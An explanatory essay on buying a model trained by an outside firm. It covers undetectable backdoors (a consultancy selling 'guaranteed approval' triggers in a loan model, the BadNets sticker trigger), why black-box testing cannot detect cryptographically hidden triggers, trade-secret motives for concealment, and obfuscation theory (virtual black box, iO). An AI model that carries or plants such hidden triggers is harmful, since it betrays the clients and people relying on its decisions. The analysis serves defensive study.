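# Buying a trained model from an outside firm: the trust problem, and obfuscation as protection for the firm's secrets

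## Why a client cannot check a bought model by testing it

An organisation that cannot train a machine-learning model itself (the client) can pay an outside company (the training firm) to train one, then rely on the model's outputs in its own decisions. Trusting the firm is a problem because it could plant behaviour in the model that serves its own interests, and it also has honest reasons not to show the client how it made the model. Cryptographers have studied obfuscation as one way to handle this situation, in which the firm rewrites the model before delivery so that it computes the same outputs but its workings are unintelligible. Other researchers propose having the client or an auditor inspect the model's internals, having the firm prove how it trained the model, or treating the model so that planted behaviour stops working even if nobody finds it. All of these have drawbacks, and a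 client would need none of them if it could rule out planted behaviour by testing the model before paying.

The usual example is a bank that wants to automate loan approval. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that asks an outside AI consultancy for a model to predict how likely each applicant is to default. The bank tests the model on representative past applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the consultancy has built the model so that a slight change to any applicant's profile secures approval, whatever the model would otherwise have decided. It then sells applicants a "guaranteed approval" service, telling each buyer which harmless-looking detail of salary or address to adjust. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues,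 2022) gives much the same example, with the change hidden in the last digits of the requested loan amount. The bank is imaginary in both papers. The example is a good one because the bank did what a careful buyer does, and because it bears the losses on the bad loans while the consultancy collects fees from both the bank and the applicants.

### What the client orders and what it gets

A model of this kind is a function that takes an applicant's details and returns a decision or a probability. Many current models are neural networks, which consist of simple computing units arranged in layers, each unit combining the outputs of the layer before it. The weights are the numbers that fix how strongly one unit influences the next, and the architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and the way they connect. The trainer starts with examples whose answers are known, called the training data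 (for the bank, past borrowers and whether they repaid), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit those answers. If F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, x_i is the i-th example, z_i is its right answer and L is a penalty for error, the algorithm searches for a Θ that makes the sum of L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) over all the examples small.

Nobody can solve that minimisation exactly for a large network, so trainers use approximate methods, which usually involve random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Two honest trainers using the same data will therefore end up with different weights, so a client has no single correct set to compare the delivered model against.

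Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* distinguishes two reasons organisations hand training over to an outside firm. Some clients have their own specialists but lack computing power. They choose the architecture and the training procedure, supply the data, and leave the firm to run the machines. They get back a set of weights for a network whose design they already know, and they can examine those weights closely. Other clients, like the bank in the example, lack expertise. They supply data and a description of the task, the firm decides what kind of network to build and how to train it, and the client checks the finished model by trying it on new cases.

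The first kind of client is in a stronger position because it wrote a specification and can check the model against it. It would immediately notice an extra component added to the network. The second kind of client has specified little beyond the task and the accuracy it expects, so almost any design would satisfy its order. Even if it has the whole model file, it may be unable to do anything with it except run it.

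Security researchers describe these positions by the access that the checker has. Black-box access means being able to submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. White-box access means having the model's full description, its architecture and all its weights. The terms describe what the client can examine, as Goldwasser and colleagues take care to point out, because elsewhere in the security literature the same words often describe what an attacker can do. Testing is what a client can do with black-box access, and any client can do it, expert or not. (Whether white-box access would reveal a planted fault is a separate and harder question.)

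Outsourced training entered the security literature as a threat in 2017, when researchers at New York University presented a short paper at a workshop on machine-learning security. The longer version, *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, describes the transaction in terms that later work has largely kept. A user sends a trainer the description of a network and a set of training data, and the trainer returns weights. The user "does not fully trust the trainer", so it measures the network's accuracy on data the trainer never saw and accepts the network only if it reaches a target fixed in advance. The target might come from the user's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or a service agreement between the two parties. *BadNets* considers both cloud training services and free libraries of ready-made models that users download and adapt. Its client lacks computing power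 but specifies the architecture itself, so it is in a better position than the bank, which cannot do that.

### What a held-out test establishes

Before accepting the model, the client runs a held-out test. It keeps back some cases whose right answers it knows, runs the model on them and counts the mistakes. This method is sound, but it leaves some questions open.

Suppose the bank tests the model on 10,000 held-out cases, drawn at random from the applications it normally receives, and the model gets every one right. If the model's true error rate on such applications were p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 cases, that chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. So the bank can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model errs on fewer than about 0.03% of ordinary applications. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If there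 are no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

Testing a model on 10,000 random loan applications can give a bank strong evidence about how it handles ordinary applications overall, but only weak evidence about rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 100,000, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 cases shows it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, the bank would need about 300,000 cases with known answers, and few lenders hold that many loans of one kind whose outcomes are settled.

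Assuming an error-free result also makes testing look more effective than it is. No model predicts loan defaults perfectly, because among borrowers who look alike on paper, some repay and others default. If a model errs on 10% of cases, chance alone can move the error rate measured on 10,000 cases by about 0.6 percentage points either way (the 95% margin). A fault in one case per 100,000 would shift the rate by only 0.001 percentage points. Even if the sample included a faulty case, it would look like one more ordinary error among about a thousand.

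This arithmetic is valid only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. That is often a reasonable assumption for accidental faults, but it fails when someone who knows of a fault deliberately submits inputs that trigger it. An input that would appear once in a billion years of ordinary business can appear every week if someone is selling it. If one applicant in a hundred bought the consultancy's advice, 1% of the bank's applications would trigger the fault, even though nothing in its test data did.

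### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only on inputs prepared with a secret known to whoever planted it. The trigger is the feature of an input that sets off the behaviour. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier with a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. The classifier mistook more than 90% of stop signs bearing the note for speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images was less than 1% lower than that of an honestly trained network.

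Honestly trained models also fail in odd ways, so an odd failure does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to an input can flip a classifier's output even when nobody tampered with its training. They call such inputs adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues list several differences between these and backdoors. The most important for a client is that a backdoor works only for those who hold the key, while anyone with enough skill may find and use a natural weakness. From the outside, a single flip looks the same in both cases. If a bank found an applicant whose refusal became an approval when one digit changed, it would not know whether the consultancy had planted the defect.

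A client has some hope of finding a trigger that is a simple mark, such as a sticker on a road sign, because there are only so many simple marks to try. But a dishonest firm can make the trigger as hard to find as a cryptographic key. Such keys are commonly 128 bits long, which allows 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If finding the trigger is equivalent to guessing a key of that length, a billion tests give the client a chance of about 3 in 10^30. At a billion tests per second, trying half the possibilities would take about 5 × 10^21 years, which is several hundred billion times the age of the universe.

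| How rare the fault is | Chance that 10,000 random tests show it | Chance that a billion random tests show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | practically certain |
| as hard to hit as a 128-bit secret | about 3 in 10^35 | about 3 in 10^30 |

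More testing helps a lot with the faults in the first four rows, which arise by accident or through clumsy tampering, but it makes no noticeable difference to the one in the last row.

These figures assume that the client tests blindly. A cleverer tester could start from a refused application and vary one field at a time, or use each answer to choose the next query. The bank would certainly want to try this, since it worries about small changes that have large effects. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then for every training procedure there is a way to plant a backdoor that no feasible test can detect from inputs and outputs alone.

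In that statement, "feasible" has its usual meaning in cryptography, so the tester may use any method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, and may choose any queries it likes. "Detect" means telling the delivered model from an honestly trained one with a success rate noticeably better than chance. The model with the backdoor must therefore be about as accurate as the honest one, since otherwise the client could tell them apart with a held-out test. This means that raising the accuracy target does not protect the client against a backdoor.

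Nobody has proved the assumption that one-way functions exist, but all cryptographic protocols rely on them, as Quanta Magazine notes. If they didn't exist, a bank's own encrypted payments would be insecure, so the lack of proof should give the bank little comfort.

A better objection is that the theorem concerns what a firm could do, not what firms actually do. It's true that a careless or unskilled cheat may well leave something a test would catch, and the theorem gives no reason to think that backdoors are common. But it does affect how much a clean test should reassure the client. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes a belief only to the extent that the evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than another. A model with an undetectable backdoor passes the bank's tests as often as a model without one. So if the bank thought before testing that there was a 2% chance of a backdoor of this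 kind, it should still think 2% after 10,000 clean cases, or a billion. The bank has learned a good deal about the model's quality from the tests, and may have ruled out crude tampering, but it must still judge the risk of skilled tampering by the opinion of the consultancy it held before testing.

The bank may not find out later from its losses either. Suppose it makes 100,000 loans a year and 5% go bad. Chance alone moves the yearly count of bad loans by about 70 in either direction, and a change in the economy moves it by far more. If the consultancy sold 100 approvals a year to people who then defaulted, it would add 100 bad loans to a total of about 5,000. The bank might discover the scheme in some other way, for instance because a customer talked, but it would be unlikely to detect it from the loan book.

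### Why a stricter contract does not help

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, who knows and does things the principal cannot observe. Here the client is the principal and the training firm is the agent. The firm has hidden information about the data it used and the design choices it made. It also takes hidden actions, which could include inserting a backdoor, because the client sees the delivered model and its outputs but not what the firm did to produce them. The risk that an agent will take advantage of being unobserved is usually called moral hazard.

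A common remedy for moral hazard is to tie payment to results. An employer who cannot watch a salesman pays him a commission, which works because sales depend on effort and the employer can count them. When a client buys a model, the result both sides can measure is accuracy on held-out cases, which an undetectable backdoor does not change. Stricter accuracy terms would push the firm to train a better model without making a backdoor less profitable. The firm could meet every term in the contract and still use the backdoor to sell approvals.

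An honest firm cannot show its honesty by passing the client's tests, because a dishonest competitor would pass them too. A client that cannot tell the two apart has reason to offer both less money, or to do the work in-house at a higher cost. The honest firm therefore has a commercial interest in offering better assurance, provided it can do so without revealing its methods.

How much remains hidden from a client depends partly on which of the two reasons it had for outsourcing. A client that lacks only computing power has dictated the procedure, so it needs to know only whether the firm followed it. A client that lacks expertise has let the firm choose the procedure too. Even a complete and truthful account of the firm's work might not help such a client much, because it would have to judge whether each choice was sensible, and it hired the firm because it could not do that.

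### How many organisations are in this position

The use of bought AI systems is best documented among British banks and insurers, because their regulators survey them regularly. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran their fourth survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, and third parties supply 39% of the AI systems they reported. Third parties supply 53% of the systems that respondents rated as highly material, meaning those with the greatest effect on the business.

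The share reported by respondents rose from 17% in 2022 to a third in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In the 2024 edition, third parties supplied 64% of the systems in risk and compliance, where a hidden fault could do a lot of harm.

Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, while 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Two years earlier, 46% of firms told the regulators that they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. The same respondents most commonly monitored models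 by accuracy and related measures, which 88% of AI-using firms tracked. Those measures are useful for most purposes, but a well-made backdoor leaves them unchanged.

The regulators published the new survey on 26 October 2026. Legal 500 notes that most of its detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, that the questions and the mix of respondents had changed since 2024, and that the results describe only the participants, not the whole sector. The trend is therefore approximate, but the rise from 17% to 39% over four years is probably too large to come entirely from a change in the sample.

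"Third-party system" also covers much more than the bank's purchase from its consultancy. Generative AI now makes up 56% of reported systems, and the three largest suppliers of models over the internet account for 54% of the relationships with such suppliers. Many of these suppliers' clients send queries to a model that stays on the supplier's machines, so they have only black-box access. The survey summaries do not give the number of firms that commissioned a model for their own use and received it, as in the transaction Gu and colleagues described. They do show that relying on models the user did not train and does not understand in depth has become normal in one heavily regulated industry.

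The client is still responsible for the model it uses. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that financial firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors and must answer for the outcomes of the AI they deploy. If the consultancy in the example sold its approvals, the bank would have to explain the loans. Clients have started to negotiate accordingly. Lewis Silkin lists rights of audit and oversight, and transparency about training data and the model's behaviour, among the terms that now receive more attention in AI contracts. Clients who seek these terms are asking the training firm for some of the information it has reason to withhold.

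## What the training firm wants to keep secret, and why

A bank that buys a loan model wants a function that turns applications into decisions, but the file it receives contains more. According to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of models that run on users' own devices, a model includes its layers, its weights and its hyperparameters (settings that the trainer fixes before training). Anyone with standard software can read all of these from an ordinary model file, and an honest training firm has good reasons to want them kept secret.

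### What a readable model gives away

The architecture shows which design the firm settled on. If the consultancy tried forty designs on loan data before one worked well, a rival who sees the winner can skip the other thirty-nine. Kalavasis and colleagues are only partly right to warn that a reader could also work out the algorithms and logic behind the training, because the file doesn't show how the firm cleaned its data or which experiments failed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats training details as a separate secret from the weights. A client that asks how the firm made the model is therefore asking it to reveal more than the file does.

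The weights are usually the firm's most valuable secret. They are the product of months of engineering, carefully chosen data and expensive computing, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out, and a competitor with a copy can reuse, adapt or sell access to the model at almost no cost. That paper is about large general-purpose models, which cost millions of dollars to train. A loan model costs far less, but the firm still spends nearly all of the money before the first sale, and a competitor can copy the model just as cheaply.

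Weights trained for one job are also useful for others. A network trained on borrowers' histories computes intermediate quantities, some of which will also help predict defaults on credit cards or mortgages. The bank could keep most of the network, replace the last layers and retrain on a modest number of new examples, instead of paying the consultancy for two more models. Kalavasis and colleagues list this kind of reuse among the things obfuscation could prevent.

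Theft is a related worry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says an attacker's most likely immediate target is the finished model's weights, and that protecting them helps prevent misuse as well as loss of intellectual property. Misuse matters more for a general-purpose language model than for a loan model, which does little harm outside a bank.

The training data may belong to other people. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how attackers can sometimes recover training records from a model or reconstruct features of them. If the consultancy pooled records from several lenders, a model delivered to one bank might expose the salaries and repayment histories of another bank's customers. The firm can't in practice tell from the weights of a large model whether the model has memorised such records.

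Lawyers disagree about whether such a model counts as personal data. According to the same paper, the Hamburg data protection authority holds that large language models do not store personal data, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to their training, inputs and outputs. The legal scholar Arga e Lima accepts that models memorise personal data, but argues that a model is anonymous for parties without reasonable means to extract it. If Arga e Lima is right, a firm could worsen its legal position by delivering readable weights, because they give the client better means of extraction. The GDPR may also prevent even a willing firm from handing over the training data itself.

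### Why white-box access makes attacks cheaper

Suppose a dishonest applicant wants to know which small change would turn a refusal into an approval. With black-box access, the obvious method is to change one field at a time, which takes one query per field. With the weights, the applicant can find the effect of a small change to each field in a single calculation, which takes about as much computation as a few runs of the model. This saves a modest amount of work on a loan form with 50 fields, but far more on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which a computer stores as about 150,000 numbers, although cleverer black-box methods narrow the gap.

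This risk remains even if the client is honest. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, note that the owner of a device can observe a model's code, parameters, memory and intermediate results, all of which a cloud service would hide. A bank that runs the model on its own servers has the same access, and so does a thief who breaks into those servers. The bank would bear the losses if fraudsters tested their applications on a stolen copy, so it shares the firm's interest in keeping the weights unreadable.

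Hiding the weights does not prevent attacks that use only the model's outputs. A rival may be able to copy a model by querying it. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that obfuscation does not stop membership inference, which is working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites an idealised account of training in which the best possible membership inference attack needs to know only how well the model fits that record. Under that account, an attacker who can calculate the fit from the outputs would gain nothing from the weights.

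Kalavasis and colleagues recommend differential privacy against such attacks. This technique adds calibrated randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result. Their claim that white-box access defeats it is too strong. When the trainer adds the randomness during training, the guarantee holds even against someone who reads all the weights. A firm could therefore protect borrowers' records and still show the client its weights, though the model would usually be less accurate. Privacy is a weaker reason for the firm to hide the weights than their commercial value.

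### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The firm might offer to explain its methods to the bank before the sale, so that the bank could judge them. The problem, as the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, is that a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost." If the firm explains which features predict default and how it built the network around them, the bank can give the job to its own staff.

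Arrow acknowledged that the problem would disappear if the seller kept enforceable rights over the use of the information. He doubted that the law could ever fully secure those rights, because information is hard to define precisely enough to own, any productive use reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A confidentiality agreement has the same difficulties. Even if the bank's analyst promises not to disclose what she learned, she will still know it when she builds her next model, and the consultancy would struggle to prove that she used it.

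Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information may value it at the average of what similar information was worth in the past. Suppose half of all consultancies have methods worth £1 million to the bank and half have methods worth £200,000. A bank that can't tell them apart would pay up to £600,000 for either, so the better firm loses up to £400,000 by selling without revealing its methods, and might be paid nothing if it explains them first.

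A finished model avoids part of the paradox. The bank can measure accuracy on held-out cases without learning anything about the method, so it can put a reasonable price on the model's performance. But it can't measure the firm's honesty with those tests, and to look for misconduct it would have to see the know-how that the firm is protecting. Leppälä, in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues against Arrow that a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant, and is really uncertain about the seller's capability and reliability. This objection fits the sale of a model well, because after testing, the buyer's main doubt is the seller's reliability.

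### Why trade-secret law rewards concealment

Companies protect algorithms and source code mainly as trade secrets, partly because copyright and patents suit them badly, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A patent holder publishes the invention and keeps the right for a fixed term, while a trade secret is protected only as long as it stays secret and its holder has taken some steps to keep it secret.

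In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, lists actual secrecy and reasonable measures as separate elements. A firm that took no precautions would therefore lose its claim even if nobody had yet discovered its method.

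The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". A company that cannot show it took such steps may lose its protection, and the Directive does not specify which steps are enough, according to the law firm note *EU Trade Secrets Directive* by Winston & Strawn. A cautious firm that doesn't know which steps a court would accept has reason to conceal more than the law requires.

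Both legal systems also permit reverse engineering, studying a finished product to learn how it works. American law excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret. Under the Directive, anyone who lawfully possesses a product may study, disassemble or test it, unless a valid duty prevents this. If the consultancy delivers a readable model and the contract is silent, trade-secret law will probably not stop the bank from studying it and using what it learns. The firm can forbid this by contract, though national law may limit such clauses. The firm can also sue outsiders who knew or should have known that a secret reached them through a breach. But if the method becomes common knowledge in the trade, winning a lawsuit won't make it secret again.

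Reverse engineering has also become much cheaper. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers could safely permit it because it took time and expertise, and that AI is removing that barrier. On SRE-Bench, which gives AI models the usual tools and a set of unfamiliar compiled programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program. Mandel and colleagues expect this to widen what counts as "readily ascertainable", which would shrink what a firm can claim as a secret. The benchmark covers ordinary software, not neural networks, but a delivered model normally comes with software that prepares its inputs, and that software may contain some of the firm's best ideas.

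Trade-secret law does not require a firm to obfuscate its model, because access controls and confidentiality agreements can count as reasonable measures to protect a secret. The law therefore gives the firm a good reason not to hand readable weights to a client without conditions, but a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The Directive also leaves in force other rules that compel disclosure to public authorities.

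### The self-serving reasons

A firm can give these honest reasons and have others that it does not mention. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that nobody should accept trade secrecy claims at face value, because they can hide bias, inefficiency and shirking. The paper is mainly about what developers and users of decision-making systems owe the public, but a client has the same problem with its training firm. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also observes that most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even where the information may not qualify.

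The most mundane motive is to hide poor work. Many firms start from a free public model and adjust it on private data, which is the standard case that Zhou and colleagues consider. This is legitimate unless the consultancy billed the bank for building a model from scratch. Standard techniques can often identify the original public model, so a firm that had overcharged would not want the client to inspect the model.

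A firm might also have trained on data it had no licence to use. The traces of training records that could expose borrowers could also show a data owner that the firm took its records. Such a firm would refuse to show the weights to avoid a lawsuit, but it could cite privacy, just as a firm refusing in order to protect its borrowers could.

Concealment can also keep the client dependent on the firm. Loan models go out of date as the economy changes, and a bank that can't read its model can't easily retrain it or hire another firm to do so. Mandel and colleagues describe a comparable case. In September 2026 Weber shut down the servers for its June smart ovens, which ended remote control and software updates. Owners asked the company to release the app's code, but Weber refused, giving the plausible reason that it uses the intellectual property in current and possibly future products.

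A firm that planted a backdoor would also want to hide the model's workings, because an inspector might find the backdoor.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest a check that doesn't require disclosing secrets. A regulator could look at how a system's errors are distributed across outcomes and groups of people, and demand an explanation if the pattern is suspicious. This could expose careless work, such as a model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one group far more often than those from other groups. It would not reveal unlicensed data, a plan to keep the client dependent or a well-made backdoor.

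### What a client can infer from secrecy

How strongly a firm's secrecy suggests dishonesty depends on how many honest firms are secretive too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of training firms are dishonest and that all of them obfuscate their models. Out of 10,000 firms, 100 are dishonest and 9,900 are honest. If 5% of the honest firms also obfuscate, that adds 495 firms, and the chance that an obfuscating firm is dishonest is 100 / (100 + 495), or about 17%. If every honest firm obfuscates, the chance is 100 / 10,000, or 1%, the same as the client's estimate before it knew anything about the firm.

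| Share of honest firms that obfuscate | Chance that an obfuscating firm is dishonest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | about 50% |
| 5% | about 17% |
| 20% | about 5% |
| 50% | about 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even if 17% of obfuscating firms are dishonest, a bank that refused to deal with any of them would turn away 495 honest firms to avoid 100 dishonest ones. It might also lose some of the best firms, since those with the most valuable methods have the most to hide. The bank would do better to treat obfuscation as a reason to ask for further assurance.

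The 17% would probably change anyway. If clients started to avoid secretive firms, dishonest firms that were confident their backdoors could survive inspection would deliver readable models. Honest firms with little to protect would do the same to avoid suspicion. Honest firms with valuable methods would have to choose between losing clients and exposing their work.

Dishonest firms gain if obfuscation becomes normal, because each honest firm that adopts it makes their secrecy look less suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that every honest firm obfuscates its model before delivery, which is the last row of the table. Nobody appears to have measured how close the real market comes to this, so a client has no reliable figure for the first column.

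## How obfuscation would let the firm deliver a model without revealing it

According to Kalavasis and colleagues, an obfuscated program must behave like the original, be about as efficient, and have code that is very hard to understand, however clear the original code was.

"Hard to understand" is more difficult to define than "the same behaviour". Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, argues that understanding an obfuscated program should be infeasible, like reading a well-encrypted message without the key, and not just tedious. Programs can be hard to understand even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Barak gives the example of a short program that prints "Hello world!" only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Any programmer can follow each line of the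 program, but nobody knows whether it will ever print anything. Cryptographers hope to use this kind of difficulty deliberately.

Software companies already hide their methods by distributing compiled code, which computers can run but people struggle to read. Kalavasis and colleagues claim that the compiled code of Microsoft Office, for example, is as inscrutable as black-box access. That overstates the protection, because AI models can now easily reverse-engineer many compiled programs. A firm with a valuable method would want protection that doesn't depend on the reader's skill.

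### The virtual black box

The ideal form of obfuscation is the virtual black box. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; full version of a 2001 paper) describes it as a program from which nobody can efficiently compute anything they couldn't also compute by submitting inputs and looking at outputs. A bank that received such a model would have the whole file but would learn no more from it than from querying a model on the consultancy's servers.

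The formal definition is about Boolean circuits, which are programs built from AND, OR and NOT gates that turn input bits into output bits. Let C be the original circuit and O(C) the obfuscated one. An attacker A reads O(C) and answers a yes-or-no question about C, such as whether a loan model uses the applicant's postcode. O(C) is a virtual black box if, for every efficient attacker A, there is an efficient simulator S that sees only C's size and its answers to queries, and says "yes" almost exactly as often:

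|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ negl(|C|)

Here |C| is the size of the circuit, S^C means S can query C, and negl is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of |C|. If the inequality holds, reading the code gives the attacker no useful advantage over querying the program.

The definition also limits the size of O(C), but only to some fixed power of C's size, which is a loose version of "about as efficient". If the power were 3, an obfuscator could turn a circuit of 1,000 gates into one of a billion.

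Barak illustrates the ideal with a credit card number. If a program outputs the number whenever someone enters 0, no obfuscator can hide it, because the obfuscated program must do the same. But if the number appears only in a comment that has no effect on the program, the obfuscated version should not reveal it. Similarly, an obfuscator can't hide the model's loan decisions from the bank, but it should hide any notes the consultancy left in the file. Most of what the consultancy wants to protect, such as the quantities its network computes on the way to a decision, falls between these extremes.

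### Why no method works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. Their proof starts with two secret random strings, a and b. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has obfuscated copies of both programs can feed the code of C into D. The result is always 1, however good the obfuscation is, because obfuscation doesn't change what either program computes. Someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess a long random string to get anything but zeros, so they could not tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. The code therefore reveals something that queries don't. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program, with an extra input bit that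 selects which one to run.

The proof is harder for circuits, because a circuit accepts inputs of only one length and the obfuscated C might be too long to fit into D. One-way functions solve this problem. The paper also constructs programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, even though queries reveal practically nothing about the code.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that these programs are contrived. A loan model doesn't take other programs as inputs, and the theorem doesn't rule out a virtual black box for it. But a firm can't avoid the theorem just by relaxing the requirements a little, because it still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited time, and if the obfuscated program has a small chance of being wrong on any given input. If factoring large numbers is hard, the theorem also holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates.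 A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, much like a unit in a neural network, so even quite shallow networks can compute functions that nobody can obfuscate in this sense.

Some functions are trivial to obfuscate because anyone can work them out from queries. Suppose the bank's model were a scorecard that multiplied each of 50 fields by a weight, added a constant and returned the total. The bank could recover all the weights and the constant with 51 queries, so a readable copy would reveal nothing that the outputs didn't. Obfuscation is useful to the consultancy only if its model is hard to reconstruct from outputs, and there is no general guarantee that a virtual black box exists for such a model.

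### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two circuits C1 and C2 have the same size k and give the same output on every input, no efficient attacker A can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

|Pr[A(O(C1)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C2)) = 1]| ≤ negl(k)

For example, the circuits x AND (y OR z) and (x AND y) OR (x AND z) output 1 for the same three of the eight possible inputs, those in which x is 1 and at least one of y and z is 1. The first circuit has two gates and the second has three, so the firm pads the first with a gate that changes nothing, such as an AND of the output with itself. If the firm then obfuscates one of the two circuits and delivers the result, the client can do no better than guess which one the firm started with.

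The client may still be able to understand the result. Barak and colleagues describe a simple obfuscator that meets the definition of iO. It goes through all circuits of the right size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the required function. It would produce the same output for both circuits in the example, so nobody could tell which one it had started from. But that output might be x AND (y OR z) with one spare gate, which anyone can read.

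This obfuscator is far too slow for anything but tiny circuits. Goldwasser and Rothblum use it in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* to show that iO gives no intuitive guarantee of hiding information, because a small circuit for a function can reveal a lot about that function.

### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition that is easier to interpret. A best-possible obfuscator produces a program that leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. They proved that this definition is equivalent to iO for efficient obfuscators.

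Barak and colleagues had already given a version of the argument. Suppose some other method, R, hides the workings of the consultancy's model M extremely well, but the consultancy has never heard of it. The consultancy pads M until it is as large as R(M), then applies iO. The padded M and R(M) are the same size and compute the same function, so their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who had R(M) could apply iO to it, so the iO version of R(M) can't reveal more than R(M) does. The model the consultancy delivers therefore can't reveal more than R(M) either.

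So if a virtual black box for the loan model exists, iO provides one without anybody having to find it, as long as the consultancy adds enough padding. This is the best argument for using iO to protect a model, but it doesn't establish whether a virtual black box for the consultancy's model exists. Goldwasser and Rothblum acknowledge that their definition gives no absolute guarantee about what the obfuscated program hides. A firm that uses iO knows that no other method would hide more at a similar size, but it doesn't know how much iO hides.

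### What the 2021 construction assumes

For more than a decade, nobody knew how to build an efficient iO obfuscator. Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013, according to Barak. It and its successors relied on new assumptions made specifically for iO, several of which other researchers later broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced for other purposes and studied for years. Jain and colleagues published the result at the STOC conference in June 2021. Each assumption is that no feasible computation can distinguish certain structured data from random data:

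- **Learning with errors (LWE):** The data are linear equations in a set of secret numbers, each with a small error added. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations by school algebra.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields:** The data are again linear equations in secret numbers, but most of them are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- **A pseudorandom generator in NC0:** This is a function that stretches n random bits into a longer string of n^(1+τ) bits, for some τ above 0. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the input bits.
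- **SXDH:** This concerns two mathematical groups linked by a special map. Someone who sees g^x and g^y in either group can't distinguish g^(xy) from g^z, where z is random.

The proof requires these problems to be harder than cryptographers usually demand. They must resist attackers whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size, though more slowly than an exponential. Lin (2021) reduced the number of assumptions to three in a talk with the same title as the paper, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*.

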